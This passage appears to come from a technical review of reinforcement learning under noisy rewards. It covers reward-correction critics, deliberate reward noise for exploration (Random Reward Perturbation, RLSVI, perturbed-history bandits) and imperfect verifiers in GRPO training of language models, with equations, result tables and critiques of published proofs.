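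Their error model divides the range of rewards into $n$ intervals of equal length $\ell$. A confusion matrix gives the probability that a reward moves from its interval to each of the others. A reward that moves keeps its relative position within the new interval. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 10 in five intervals. A true reward of 3.4 lies in the second interval. If the error moves it up three intervals to the fifth, the learner observes 9.4.

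The correction works in three steps:

1. From the state, the action and the next state, the critic predicts a probability for each interval of the observed reward.
2. The program takes the most probable interval as the true one.
3. It shifts the observed reward by the number of intervals between the observed and the presumed true interval. In the example, 9.4 moves down by three intervals and becomes 3.4 again.

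If the critic picks the right interval, the learner recovers the true reward exactly, whereas surrogate rewards are right only on average. But because the critic uses the most common value rather than the mean, it can fail where surrogate rewards don't, when the true reward is itself random. For example, if an action's true reward is 10 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, its most common reward is in the lowest interval, and the correction would remove the rare rewards of 10 as if they were errors. Chen and colleagues avoid this case by assuming that the state, action and next state together determine the true reward.

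The loss used to train the critic penalises a prediction more the further it is from the correct interval. An ordinary classification loss penalises all wrong intervals equally, so the critic tends to ignore the rare high rewards that a learner first receives as it improves. On HalfCheetah, the average score was 2,127 with the distance-based loss and 852 with the ordinary one.

The basic version requires the number of intervals and the range of rewards as inputs. A more general version estimates both. To find the number of intervals, it trains several critics, each with a different number. With too few intervals, different errors fall into the same interval, so the loss is low. The loss rises as the number of intervals grows and levels off at the true number, which is chosen by a vote across the critics. The program estimates the range from the rewards of the latest 20 epochs, because old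 rewards from a poor policy would keep the estimated maximum too low. On HalfCheetah with clean rewards, using only recent rewards raised the score from 1,668 to 2,698.

Chen and colleagues tested both versions with PPO on four simulated robots, using three choices for the number of intervals and four noise rates from 0.1 to 0.7, for a total of 48 settings. They averaged over 50 seeds, far more than Wang and colleagues used. Each version scored highest, or within 5% of the highest, in 44 of the 48 settings. Reward estimation, the best competitor in both comparisons, did so in 11 settings in the first and 12 in the second.

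The comparison also included surrogate rewards computed from the true confusion matrix. They did well on Hopper and Reacher but did worse than uncorrected PPO on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, even though their averages were right. Chen and colleagues suggest that the correction is limited because it uses only the observed reward, while their critic also uses the state and action. They also mention that the correction stretches the scale of the rewards, which they did not tune for these robots. An unbiased reward can therefore still lead to poor learning if its variance or scale is unsuitable.

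The tests favour a method that looks for the most common value. At a noise rate of 0.7, the true interval gets 30% of the readings, and the other 70% are spread over at least five other intervals. With only two levels, the same noise rate would make the wrong level the most common one. The critic therefore depends on the same assumption as a majority vote, in a weaker form.

The critic had little to correct under ordinary zero-mean noise. The table gives average scores without noise and with normally distributed noise, the latter averaged over standard deviations of 1, 1.5 and 2. Higher scores are better, including for Reacher, whose scores are negative.

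| Noise | Method | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| normal | PPO | 2699 | 2736 | 2049 | −10.1 |
| normal | reward estimation | 2709 | 2872 | 2084 | −17.0 |
| normal | distributional critic | 2823 | 2799 | 2101 | −10.9 |
| none | PPO | 2123 | 2621 | 2222 | −4.9 |
| none | reward estimation | 2689 | 2736 | 2237 | −5.5 |
| none | distributional critic | 2754 | 2698 | 2129 | −4.9 |

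On the first three robots, the methods differ by 5% or less under noise. Reward estimation improved on PPO by far less here than Romoff and colleagues reported with weaker noise on the same four robots, so its benefit seems to depend heavily on the implementation.

Uncorrected PPO scored 27% higher on Hopper with normally distributed noise than without it, and 4% higher on HalfCheetah, but it scored lower with noise on the other two robots. Chen and colleagues attribute the gain on Hopper to exploration. Wang and colleagues offered the same guess when some of their learners did better with surrogate rewards than with true ones. Neither paper measured exploration directly.

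## Noise added on purpose to widen exploration

Wang and colleagues conjectured, but did not test, that the noise left over from their correction made some learners explore more. Ma and colleagues add noise to clean rewards to increase exploration and report large gains on simulated robots, although their theory doesn't explain the gains. Two older families of methods also add noise to rewards and have theoretical guarantees. They redraw the noise on all past rewards before each new decision or episode, and its effect fades only where the learner has collected data.

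### Random Reward Perturbation

The method, called Random Reward Perturbation, adds a normally distributed error to every reward and reduces its standard deviation linearly during training:

$$\tilde r_t = r_t + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \varepsilon_t \sim \mathcal N(0,\sigma_t^2), \qquad \sigma_t = \sigma_0 \max\Big(0,\; 1-\frac{t}{\lambda T}\Big).$$

Here $T$ is the length of training and $\lambda$ is the fraction of it that includes noise. The default settings are $\sigma_0 = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.3$, so the last 70% of training uses the true rewards.

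The idea came from novelty bonuses, which are extra rewards for reaching unfamiliar states. Computing them usually requires additional neural networks. Early in training, almost every state is unfamiliar and the networks' predictions are nearly random, so the bonuses are nearly random too. Ma and colleagues reasoned that random numbers might then work about as well and require almost no computation.

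The method has been built into two algorithms, PPO and Soft Actor-Critic (SAC). PPO learns from a batch of recent experience and then discards it, so the program adds noise at the current level to each reward straight away. SAC stores its experience and reuses it many times, so the program draws noise for each step at the initial level, stores it beside the true reward, and scales it down to the current level whenever it replays that step. If it stored only the noisy reward, old noise would remain in the data after the noise was supposed to have ended.

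The printed SAC algorithm probably contains a misprint, since it applies the limit at zero to the error itself, as $\max(0,\ \varepsilon(1-t/\lambda T))$, while the PPO version limits the scale. Read literally, the SAC formula removes every negative error, which leaves an average bonus of about 0.4 per step at the start. After the noise period, $1-t/\lambda T$ is negative, so the formula would turn negative errors into growing positive ones.

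### Results on simulated robots

Ma and colleagues tested the method on nine tasks: three with walking robots in MuJoCo, three with a robotic arm and three with a robotic hand. Each task had a sparse version, with a reward of 1 for meeting the goal and 0 otherwise, and a dense version that rewarded partial progress. The learning curves average five random seeds, and the final scores average 100 tests of the trained policies.

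The table gives the scores for one task of each kind. In CheetahFar a two-legged robot must run forward, in RobotPick an arm must lift a block and place it, and in HandEgg a hand must turn an egg-shaped object. RND rewards states where a network predicts poorly, NovelD rewards increases in novelty from one state to the next, and ExploRS combines a novelty bonus with a learned reward.

| Task | SAC | SAC, noise | PPO | PPO, noise | RND | NovelD | ExploRS |
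|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheetahFar, sparse | 4.8 | 124.0 | 22.4 | 101.4 | 115.9 | 4.9 | 120.6 |
| RobotPick, sparse | 11.0 | 48.5 | 0.4 | 45.4 | 43.2 | 40.9 | 52.1 |
| HandEgg, sparse | 0.6 | 74.2 | 0.9 | 79.3 | 0.1 | 84.5 | 83.4 |
| CheetahFar, dense | 291.4 | 583.3 | 297.7 | 487.3 | 329.1 | 502.2 | 402.0 |
| RobotPick, dense | 0.1 | 19.0 | 0.1 | 21.9 | 24.5 | 22.7 | 23.5 |
| HandEgg, dense | 48.9 | 71.6 | 63.1 | 69.2 | 78.1 | 72.4 | 72.2 |

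Noise raised the score of both algorithms on every task and with both kinds of reward. On the sparse tasks, the plain algorithms mostly scored close to 0, and so did NoisyNet, which adds noise to the network's weights. ExploRS, the strongest competitor, beat both noisy algorithms in 12 of the 18 settings. The novelty methods usually needed fewer training steps but more computation.

The gains don't depend on one exact setting. Ma and colleagues also tried initial variances of 0.5 and 1.5, and noise periods of 10% and 50% of training. The noisy versions beat the plain ones in all 72 comparisons with sparse rewards and in 68 of 72 with dense rewards. Three of the four exceptions occurred with the shortest noise period. But individual scores varied a lot. When the arm had to slide a block to a target with sparse rewards, PPO scored 5.0, 17.8 and 9.7 at the three variances.

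The smaller differences are hard to judge because the tables give a spread of 0.00 for many scores, even with continuous rewards, and an infinite spread for a few. The gains over plain SAC and PPO on sparse tasks are so large that this hardly matters, but the ranking among the noisy algorithms and the novelty methods is less certain.

Only one experiment recorded where the learner went. In MountainCar, a car in a valley has to rock back and forth to reach the top of a hill. It receives a reward of 1 at the top, and everywhere else it is penalized for using force. Plain SAC soon learned to apply no force. With noise added, SAC visited a wider range of positions and found the top about as quickly as RND and ExploRS did. Wang and colleagues could have tested their conjecture by recording where their own learners went.

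Noise likely helped in MountainCar by hiding the force penalty. Without noise, the car learns from that penalty to stay still before it has ever reached the goal. This would resemble Gureckis and Love's farming experiment, where the better option also had the lower immediate reward.

### Random bonuses in Atari games

Aenugu (2020) asked in *Perturbation-based exploration methods in deep reinforcement learning* whether novelty bonuses help because they track novelty or simply because they disturb the reward. Aenugu replaced these bonuses with random ones of up to 0.1, given about half the time, and trained PPO on 47 Atari games for 10 million steps with five seeds.

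The bonuses raised the score in 23 of the 47 games. With ACKTR, another policy-gradient algorithm, they raised it in 16 of 33. Aenugu calls these results considerable evidence of improvement, but bonuses with no systematic effect would also raise the score in about half of the games. Some changes were large. On Jamesbond, PPO's score rose from 561 to 1,855, while on Kangaroo it fell from 9,929 to 207.

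These bonuses are never negative, so they aren't zero-mean noise. They give the learner a small reward for every extra step and could favour survival over scoring, as false positive rewards did in the Atari experiments by Wang and colleagues. Aenugu acknowledges as a major limitation that the study never compared random bonuses with real novelty bonuses. Ma and colleagues later made that comparison on robots, and the random errors did nearly as well.

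### Does noise make behaviour more varied?

Ma and colleagues try to prove that reward noise widens exploration. Their first lemma concerns a network trained on targets with added noise. It measures the spread of the network's outputs, meaning their variance across a set of $N$ inputs. For small steps, one update with learning rate $\alpha$ on a batch of $B$ examples gives

$$\tilde f(x) \approx f(x) + \frac{\alpha}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} K(x,x_i)\,\varepsilon_i,$$

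where $f$ is the network after the same update without noise, and $K(x,x_i)$ measures how strongly an update on input $x_i$ moves the output at $x$. The errors average to zero, so the expected output stays the same. For a network with one output, the expected spread rises by

$$\frac{\alpha^2\sigma^2}{B^2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\big(K(x_j,x_i)-\bar K(x_i)\big)^2,$$

where $\bar K(x_i)$ is the average of $K(x_j,x_i)$ over the $N$ inputs. This is positive unless each example moves all the outputs equally.

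The lemma is right on average, although a particular draw of the errors can reduce the spread. The printed proof mistakenly pulls the errors out of the sum, as if every example had the same influence. This doesn't affect the sign, but it introduces a factor of $B$ that makes the effect seem to grow with the batch size, when larger batches average out the noise.

Ma and colleagues add that the effect accumulates over successive steps. This accumulation is limited because, with a constant step size, the fluctuations of an estimate level off, as they do in a simple bandit.

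A wider spread of Q-values does not necessarily produce a more varied policy. If both actions have a Q-value of 0 in one state and 10 in another, a softmax policy chooses between them with equal probability in both states. Within a single state, a larger difference between Q-values makes the agent more predictable. At a softmax temperature of 1, for example, an agent with Q-values of 0 and 3 takes the second action 95% of the time.

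The second lemma connects outputs to behaviour. It takes two functions that map each state to the next one, and claims that the function with the larger spread of outputs always produces more varied paths. Four states on a line are enough to refute this:

| Current state | Next state, first function | Next state, second function |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | −3 | −3 |
| −1 | −1 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | −3 |

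Over the four states, the first function's outputs have a variance of 5 and the second's have a variance of 9. If half of the paths start at −1 and half at 1, the first function keeps them where they are, so the variance between paths is 1 at every step. The second function moves all the paths to 3 and then to −3, where they remain, so the variance between paths is 0 after the start.

The spread over a fixed set of inputs can differ from the spread over the states that the agent reaches, and the proof does not account for this. It also sets the variance of the starting states to zero. Two deterministic functions would then each produce a single path repeated $N$ times, so neither set of paths could be more varied than the other. The theorems about deep Q-networks and actor-critic methods depend on this lemma, so they remain unproved.

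### Varied behaviour and useful exploration

Even a valid proof that behaviour becomes more varied wouldn't show that the learner finds anything useful. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example that illustrates the difference. A boat starts in the top left corner of a grid with $N$ rows and $N$ columns. At each step it moves down one row and either left or right. A chest in the bottom right corner contains either treasure, with a reward of 1, or a bomb, with a reward of −1, and the learner doesn't know which. Moving right towards the chest carries a small penalty, 0.01 in total.

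The boat reaches the chest only if it goes right every time. A learner that moves at random has the most varied behaviour possible, but its chance of opening the chest in any one episode is $(1/2)^N$, or about one in a million for $N = 20$. A learner that always goes right has no variety at all and opens the chest in its first episode. (The learner also has to find out which of two buttons means "right" in each square, which adds at most $N$ episodes if it heads for the chest whenever it can.)

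Reward noise can make training runs differ from one another while narrowing the range of behaviour within each run. If all the true rewards are 0, the noise makes a policy-gradient learner drift towards one action, as it did in the bandit with equal means, and that action varies from run to run.

This drift may still help on tasks with sparse rewards. Errors in the reward change the policy, and the change lasts for many steps, whereas random choices of action tend to cancel each other out. For example, a robot whose policy has drifted towards leaning forward will keep leaning forward. This could explain why noise helped PPO on tasks where it otherwise learned nothing. However, nothing directs the drift towards states the learner has little data on. Ma and colleagues expect the method to struggle when rewards are extremely sparse or very many steps away.

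### Refitting values to noisy copies of past rewards

Osband and colleagues direct the noise towards whatever the learner is uncertain about. Their algorithm, randomised least-squares value iteration (RLSVI), works as follows:

1. Before each episode, the program copies all the stored experience and adds a fresh normal error to every copied reward.
2. It draws a random initial guess for each Q-value, so that untried actions get random values too.
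3. It fits the Q-values to the noisy copies by least squares, with a penalty for moving away from the initial guesses.
4. The learner takes the action with the highest fitted value throughout the episode.
5. The program adds the new experience, with its true rewards, to the store and discards the noisy copies.

The added noise is meant to imitate Thompson sampling, a method for bandits. Thompson sampling keeps a posterior for each arm, which is a probability distribution over the arm's mean reward given the data so far. In every round, it draws one value from each posterior and pulls the arm with the highest draw. It therefore pulls each arm with the probability, given the data, that the arm is the best one.

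Keeping such a distribution is difficult in large problems, but refitting to noisy data can replace it. Russo (2019), in *Worst-Case Regret Bounds for Exploration via Randomized Value Functions*, illustrates this with a single unknown mean $\theta$. Before any data, $\theta$ has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $\beta$. Each reward $y_i$ equals $\theta$ plus normal noise of the same variance. After $n$ rewards, Bayes' rule gives a normal posterior with

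$$\text{mean } \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^n y_i, \qquad \text{variance } \frac{\beta}{n+1}.$$

Now add an error $w_i$ of variance $\beta$ to each reward, draw a guess $\tilde\theta$ from the initial distribution, and fit by least squares. The result is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{n+1}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^n (y_i+w_i) + \tilde\theta\Big).$$

The added terms have mean zero, so $\hat\theta$ has the same mean as the posterior. They contribute the average of $n+1$ independent draws of variance $\beta$, so $\hat\theta$ has variance $\beta/(n+1)$, which also matches the posterior. Fitting once to noisy data therefore gives an exact draw from the posterior. Osband and colleagues prove the same result for linear regression with any number of parameters.

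Suppose $\beta = 1$, and the learner has tried arm A 99 times and arm B 3 times. Arm A has a posterior mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, while arm B has a posterior mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Arm B gets the higher draw about 35% of the time, so the learner keeps testing it. If B still has a posterior mean of 0.3 after 99 tries, the chance falls to about 8%.

In tasks with several steps, the match with a posterior is only approximate. Russo points out that a value function doesn't determine the probabilities of the next states, so Bayes' rule can't be applied to it directly. Osband and colleagues say their algorithm doesn't combine information as well as a fully Bayesian method would.

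Unlike Random Reward Perturbation, RLSVI redraws the errors on old rewards, and this difference is crucial. If a learner keeps a simple average for each action and each reward gets one permanent error, the average also has an error that shrinks like $\sigma/\sqrt n$. But when that error is negative, the learner avoids the action and the error stays, just as the $\varepsilon$-greedy learner came to avoid the noisy arm. With RLSVI, a low draw lasts for only one episode, and the next may be high enough to make the learner try the action again, even if the true rewards were also low by chance. Vivanti and colleagues' adaptive noise addresses the same problem by making the safe arm noisy as well.

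### Holding the noise for a whole episode

Redrawing the noise too often also causes problems. In the boat example, a learner that has not yet opened the chest assigns equal probability to treasure and a bomb. If it draws a value for the chest once per episode, it draws treasure in about half of the episodes, and in those it steers right all the way. Osband and colleagues calculate that it learns the best policy within $2N$ episodes on average, or 40 for $N = 20$.

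If the learner instead drew a new value at every step, it would go right after a high draw and left after a low one. It would need $N$ high draws in a row to reach the chest, so the average wait would again be about $2^N$ episodes. A 1998 algorithm by Dearden and colleagues redraws its values at every step, and Osband and colleagues say this is why it doesn't achieve multi-step exploration.

The errors also have to stay the same while the program computes the values. Value iteration starts with the rewards one step ahead and extends the horizon by a step with each pass through the data. Suppose the learner has tried some action only once and could take it in each of the next 100 steps. If all the passes use the same error, its effects add up, and the total has a standard deviation 100 times that of one error. With a fresh error in each pass, high and low draws partly cancel, and the standard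 deviation of the total is only 10 times that of one error. A state far from the uncertain action would then be much less likely to get a strongly optimistic value.

With a fixed set of errors, uncertainty spreads backwards through the values. Where the learner has plenty of data, the errors average out and the fitted values are accurate. An action it has tried only once keeps a large error, which raises or lowers the value of every state that leads to it. In some episodes the error makes that value high, and the learner takes many steps to reach the action and try it again.

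### How fast the noise must shrink

The noise has to offset the estimation error, which falls like $1/\sqrt n$ after $n$ tries. If the noise shrinks faster, the learner may never again choose an action whose value it has underestimated. If the noise doesn't shrink, the learner never settles on one action. For example, if two actions differ in value by 0.1 and each gets noise with a constant standard deviation of 0.5, the learner would pick the worse one about 44% of the time forever.

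RLSVI gets the right rate automatically, because the errors on $n$ rewards average out. In Russo's version, the noise on a Q-value has standard deviation

$$\sqrt{\frac{\beta_k}{n+1}}, \qquad \beta_k = \tfrac12 S H^3 \log(2HSAk),$$

where $k$ is the number of the episode, $H$ its length, and $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions. The count $n$ is separate for each state, action and time step. In Random Reward Perturbation, by contrast, the noise follows a clock. It ends after 30% of training in every state, whether the learner has been there a million times or never.

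Russo's proof has three main steps. First, except in rare cases where the estimates are badly wrong, the noise is large enough to make the fitted value at least as high as the true optimal value in at least about 16% of episodes, which is the chance that a normal variable exceeds its mean by at least one standard deviation. Second, the regret is at most a constant times the errors in predicting the value of the policies the learner follows, plus a small term for the rare cases. Third, those errors shrink because the learner collects data on the same policies.

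This proof requires very large noise. With ten states, two actions and episodes of ten steps, $\beta_k$ is about 64,000 in the thousandth episode. The noise for an untried action then has a standard deviation of about 254, while an episode can earn at most 10.

### Regret bounds

Russo's result holds for every finite problem with rewards between 0 and 1. After $K$ episodes, the expected regret is at most

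$$\tilde O\big(H^3 S^{3/2}\sqrt{AK}\big),$$

where $\tilde O$ leaves out constants and logarithms. The regret per episode therefore falls at least as fast as $1/\sqrt K$, up to logarithms. No such guarantee is possible for $\varepsilon$-greedy exploration, which can need a number of episodes that grows exponentially with the number of states. Russo says that the bound isn't the best known for such problems and conjectures that a factor of $S$ could be removed. *Improved Worst-Case Regret Bounds for Randomized Least-Squares Value Iteration* (2020) later tightened the analysis.

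Osband and colleagues had earlier proved a smaller bound for regret averaged over randomly drawn problems,

$$\tilde O\big(H\sqrt{SAHK}\big).$$

This bound is within a factor of $\sqrt H$ of a known lower bound, though the lower bound is for the worst-case problem, not the average. An algorithm can also do well on average but badly on rare problems, which is why Russo sought a worst-case bound.

For ten states, two actions and ten steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, Russo's bound falls below 1 per episode after about two billion episodes. The average-case bound does so after 20,000.

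### Perturbed-history exploration

The same idea works in a bandit without value iteration. In *Perturbed-History Exploration in Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kveton, Szepesvári and colleagues (2019) add random pseudo-rewards to the record of past rewards in every round, then pull the arm with the highest resulting average. The number of pseudo-rewards grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Redrawing the pseudo-rewards every round does not weaken exploration, because each round has only one step.

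Suppose the learner adds two fair coin flips, each worth 0 or 1, for every real reward. Arm A has averaged 0.5 over 100 pulls. Arm B has a true mean of 0.6, but its first two rewards were both 0. A learner that always picked the higher average would never return to B. With the coin flips, B's perturbed average is the number of heads in four flips divided by six. A's perturbed average stays close to 0.5, and B's beats it about 19% of the time, so the learner will probably try B again within a few rounds.

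The flips average 0.5 rather than 0, but this doesn't favour any arm. Every arm has two flips per reward, so each arm's expected average moves two thirds of the way towards 0.5 and the order of the arms stays the same. Relative to the gaps between arms, adding $a$ flips per reward has the same effect as adding zero-mean noise with standard deviation $\sqrt a/(2\sqrt n)$ to an arm's average after $n$ pulls, so the noise again shrinks at the same rate as the estimation error.

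Kveton and colleagues prove near-optimal regret bounds, both for given gaps between the arms and for the worst possible gaps. As in Russo's proof, the main step is showing that the random rewards make an underestimated arm look good often enough. *Perturbed-History Exploration in Stochastic Linear Bandits* (2019) extends the method to arms that share features by fitting a linear model to the real and pseudo-rewards together. A larger $a$ increases exploration, and the paper argues informally that any $a$ above 1 is enough for regret to grow more slowly than the number of rounds.

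## Imperfect verifiers in language-model training

Kveton and colleagues choose how much noise to add. Developers who train language models to reason have less control over the noise, because it comes from the verifier, the program that marks the model's answers. The verifier may compare a final number with an answer key or run the model's code against a set of tests. An answer that passes gets a reward of 1, and any other answer gets 0. This approach is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

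A verifier can reject a correct answer (a false negative), such as 12/36 when the key has 1/3, or accept a wrong one (a false positive), such as a program whose bug the tests miss. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of such mistakes and found that rules for matching answers mostly produce false negatives, while language models used as judges mostly produce false positives. On MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, one rule-based checker had a false-negative rate of 10.4% and no false positives. A language-model verifier had a false-negative rate of 16.2% and a false-positive rate of 33.6%.

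In the notation used for flipped rewards, $e_+$ is the false-negative rate and $e_-$ the false-positive rate. As before, constant rates shrink the average gap between correct and wrong answers from 1 to

$$J = 1 - e_+ - e_-,$$

which is 0.90 for the rule-based checker and 0.50 for the language model.

### GRPO and group normalisation

Most of this research uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a policy-gradient algorithm. Unlike PPO, as *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains, it trains no value network and compares answers to the same prompt instead:

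1. The model samples a group of $G$ answers to one prompt.
2. The verifier gives each answer a mark $r_i$ of 0 or 1.
3. The program subtracts the group's mean mark and divides by its standard deviation, which gives the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

4. The program makes every token (a word or part of a word) in an answer more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

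If two of eight answers pass, each of the two gets an advantage of 1.73 and each of the other six gets −0.58. If all eight get the same mark, every advantage is 0 and the group has no effect.

The update is also clipped. If $w$ is the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, the objective for that token is

$$\min\big(wA_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(w,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big).$$

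With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the gradient for a token in a good answer drops to zero once the token's probability has risen by 20%. Many programs also subtract a penalty of $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the starting model, which measures how far the policy has moved.

### What normalisation does to noise

In REINFORCE, zero-mean noise leaves the average gradient unchanged. In GRPO, it shrinks the average gradient because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which the noise raises. Suppose half of the answers in a large group are correct, with a reward of 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one. The rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5, so a correct answer's advantage exceeds a wrong one's by 1/0.5 = 2. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 raises the variance of the rewards from 0.25 to 1.25 and their standard deviation to 1.12. The average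 gap between correct and wrong answers' advantages falls to 0.89, or 45% of its former size. The advantages still have a variance of 1, but correctness accounts for only a fifth of it.

The lead shrinks more for hard prompts, so a higher learning rate would not make up for the loss equally across prompts. If the model solves a prompt 5% of the time, the same noise reduces the lead to 21% of its former size.

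Flipped marks have a similar effect. If the model solves a prompt with probability $p$, an answer passes with probability $q = e_- + Jp$, and the lead in a large group is

$$\frac{J}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}.$$

With a false-negative rate of 20% and a false-positive rate of 10%, the lead shrinks to 70% of its noise-free size at $p = 0.5$ and to 45% at $p = 0.05$.

Flips also create updates where there should be none. If all eight answers in a group are wrong, correct marking has no effect on the policy. With a false-positive rate of 10%, at least one of them passes 57% of the time. If only one passes, it gets an advantage of 2.65, more than a correct answer gets when two of eight pass. All the wrong answers are equally likely to pass, so the error in the update averages to zero, but individual errors still make the policy drift.

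This may explain a result in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, which trained models on programming problems. Gupta and Joshi report that reversing all the marks in up to 15% of groups kept the best validation reward within 2 points of the clean run, but flipping 10% of individual marks lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. Reversing a group in which every answer is wrong gives eight identical marks, which normalisation discards. Flipping individual marks in the same group usually produces an update.

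### Resampled flips mainly slow learning

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, asked whether such flips only slow GRPO down or change where it ends up. For a simplified model with one correct and one wrong answer, small steps and no KL penalty, they derived

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the observed marks. The factor $p^2(1-p)^2$ is the one that appeared in the two-action gradient bandit. Since everything else on the right is positive, the sign of $J$ determines the direction. Any positive $J$ eventually leads to full accuracy, and any negative one to none.

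They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to write Python programs. They used 10,239 training problems, sampled eight answers per group, and drew the flips independently for each answer. The table gives the share of 594 validation problems solved on the first attempt, averaged over five runs. Before training, the model solved 12.8%.

| $J$ | False positives | False negatives | Problems solved |
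|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The gain was roughly proportional to $J$. It was 73% of the clean gain at $J = 0.7$, and 40% or 23% at $J = 0.3$, depending on the type of error. The noisy runs learned more slowly, but Rad and colleagues acknowledge that they might have caught up if training had not stopped after 1,410 updates.

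False positives did more harm than false negatives at the same $J$. Rad and colleagues see this as support for their theory, but the theory predicts the opposite for late training, when the share of wrong answers should fall like $1/t^2$ without false negatives and only like $1/t$ with them. Early training explains the result better. For a prompt that the model solves 13% of the time, in groups of eight, the average lead of a correct answer works out to about 0.75 with 70% false negatives and 0.60 with 70% false positives. With the false negatives, most groups contain no passes and have no effect, whereas with the false positives, most groups produce an update that is mostly noise.

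The collapse at $J = -0.1$ was much faster than one would expect from a value so close to zero. Rad and colleagues attribute this to answers that ran past the length limit. The software scored these 0 even if they were heading toward a correct solution, which added false negatives and lowered $J$ further.

### A KL penalty lowers the endpoint

El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues proved in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that flips lower the final accuracy if training includes a KL penalty. The penalty pulls the policy back towards the starting model, and a weaker signal can't pull as far in the other direction. In their model, the probability of a correct answer after each round is

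$$p_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{1-p_0}{p_0}\exp\!\Big(-\dfrac{J}{\beta\,\sigma}\Big)},$$

where $p_0$ is the starting model's accuracy and $\sigma$ again the standard deviation of the marks, which depends on the current $p$. Starting from an accuracy of 20% with $\beta = 1$, repeated rounds lead to 68% with clean marks. With 20% false negatives and 10% false positives they lead to 50%, however long training lasts.

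This agrees with Rad and colleagues, who set $\beta$ to 0 in their experiment but found the same kind of intermediate endpoint when they added a penalty to their equation. The size of the loss depends on $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.001$, a value used in practice, the formula gives almost 100% with or without the flips.

In El Mansouri and colleagues' experiments, independent reward flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Gupta and Joshi point out that these runs had a KL penalty, a fixed number of epochs and no clipping of the probability ratio. In a short additional test with clipping restored, the noisy runs improved by about 6 points, so part of the drop may come from the set-up.

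### Two corrections for known error rates

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, by Cai, Wang and colleagues, proposes two corrections. The corrections assume that error rates are constant, that $J$ is above zero, and that errors depend only on whether the answer is correct.

The backward correction is the surrogate reward for two levels. It replaces the observed mark $\tilde r$ with

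$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - e_-}{1 - e_+ - e_-},$$

which requires both error rates.

The forward correction leaves the mark alone and multiplies each answer's log-probability gradient by a weight, which is $e_+$ if the answer passes and $e_+ - 1$ if it fails. For a correct answer the average weight is

$$(1-e_+)\,e_+ + e_+(e_+-1) = 0,$$

and for a wrong one it is $-J$. The average update therefore only makes wrong answers less likely. Since probabilities sum to 1, this is the same as making correct answers more likely, and the average update equals $J$ times the true gradient. The formula contains only the false-negative rate.

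To estimate the false-negative rate during training, Cai and colleagues use an appeals mechanism that sends a random 10% of the answers rejected by the rule-based checker to TinyV, a language-model verifier with 1.5 billion parameters. Suppose the checker accepts 300 of 1,000 answers, and TinyV receives 70 of the 700 rejected ones and accepts 10. The estimated number of false negatives is 10/0.1 = 100, so the estimated rate is 100/(300 + 100) = 25%. The program smooths this rate over successive updates. The estimate assumes that the checker has no false positives and that TinyV's judgments are correct.

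### Normalisation cancels the corrections

GRPO's normalisation undoes both corrections. The surrogate reward is a linear function of the observed mark. Subtracting the group mean removes the constant, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the factor $1/J$. With two passes in a group of eight and error rates of 20% and 10%, the surrogate rewards are 1.286 and −0.143, and the normalised advantages are 1.73 and −0.58, exactly as without the correction. The forward weight is the observed mark minus the constant $1 - e_+$, so it cancels too. (The small constant that most programs add to the denominator makes a negligible difference.)

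Cai and colleagues recognise this problem, and their pipeline never divides by the group's current standard deviation. For the backward correction, it subtracts the average surrogate reward of the other answers in the group and divides by a fixed or slowly changing number. For the forward correction, it uses the weights directly as advantages, without subtracting a group mean.

But with these changes, the error rates have little effect on training. In the backward version, subtracting the other answers' average removes $e_-$ from the numerator, so the advantage is the ordinary centred mark times a constant. This constant acts like a change of learning rate. It can change the reward's weight relative to the KL penalty, but the AdamW optimiser otherwise largely cancels it, because AdamW divides each step by the recent size of the gradients. The backward method is therefore close to plain GRPO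 on the noisy marks without the division by the standard deviation.

The forward version amounts to a fixed baseline of $1 - e_+$. A baseline doesn't change the average gradient, so the average direction would be right even with a bad estimate of $e_+$. Cai and colleagues concede that such a constant has no effect on average in an unclipped gradient estimate, but argue that it matters in finite batches with clipping and a KL penalty.

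The baseline does change individual updates. With $e_+ = 0.2$, a pass has an advantage of 0.2 and a fail has an advantage of −0.8. If every answer in a group fails, the update therefore lowers the probability of all of them, whereas GRPO would ignore the group. In Chung and colleagues' terms, such a high baseline is non-committal, and it might help the model keep exploring on hard prompts. But it doesn't reduce variance on those prompts. If 13.5% of answers pass, the mean squared advantage is almost five times what it would be with the average mark as the baseline.

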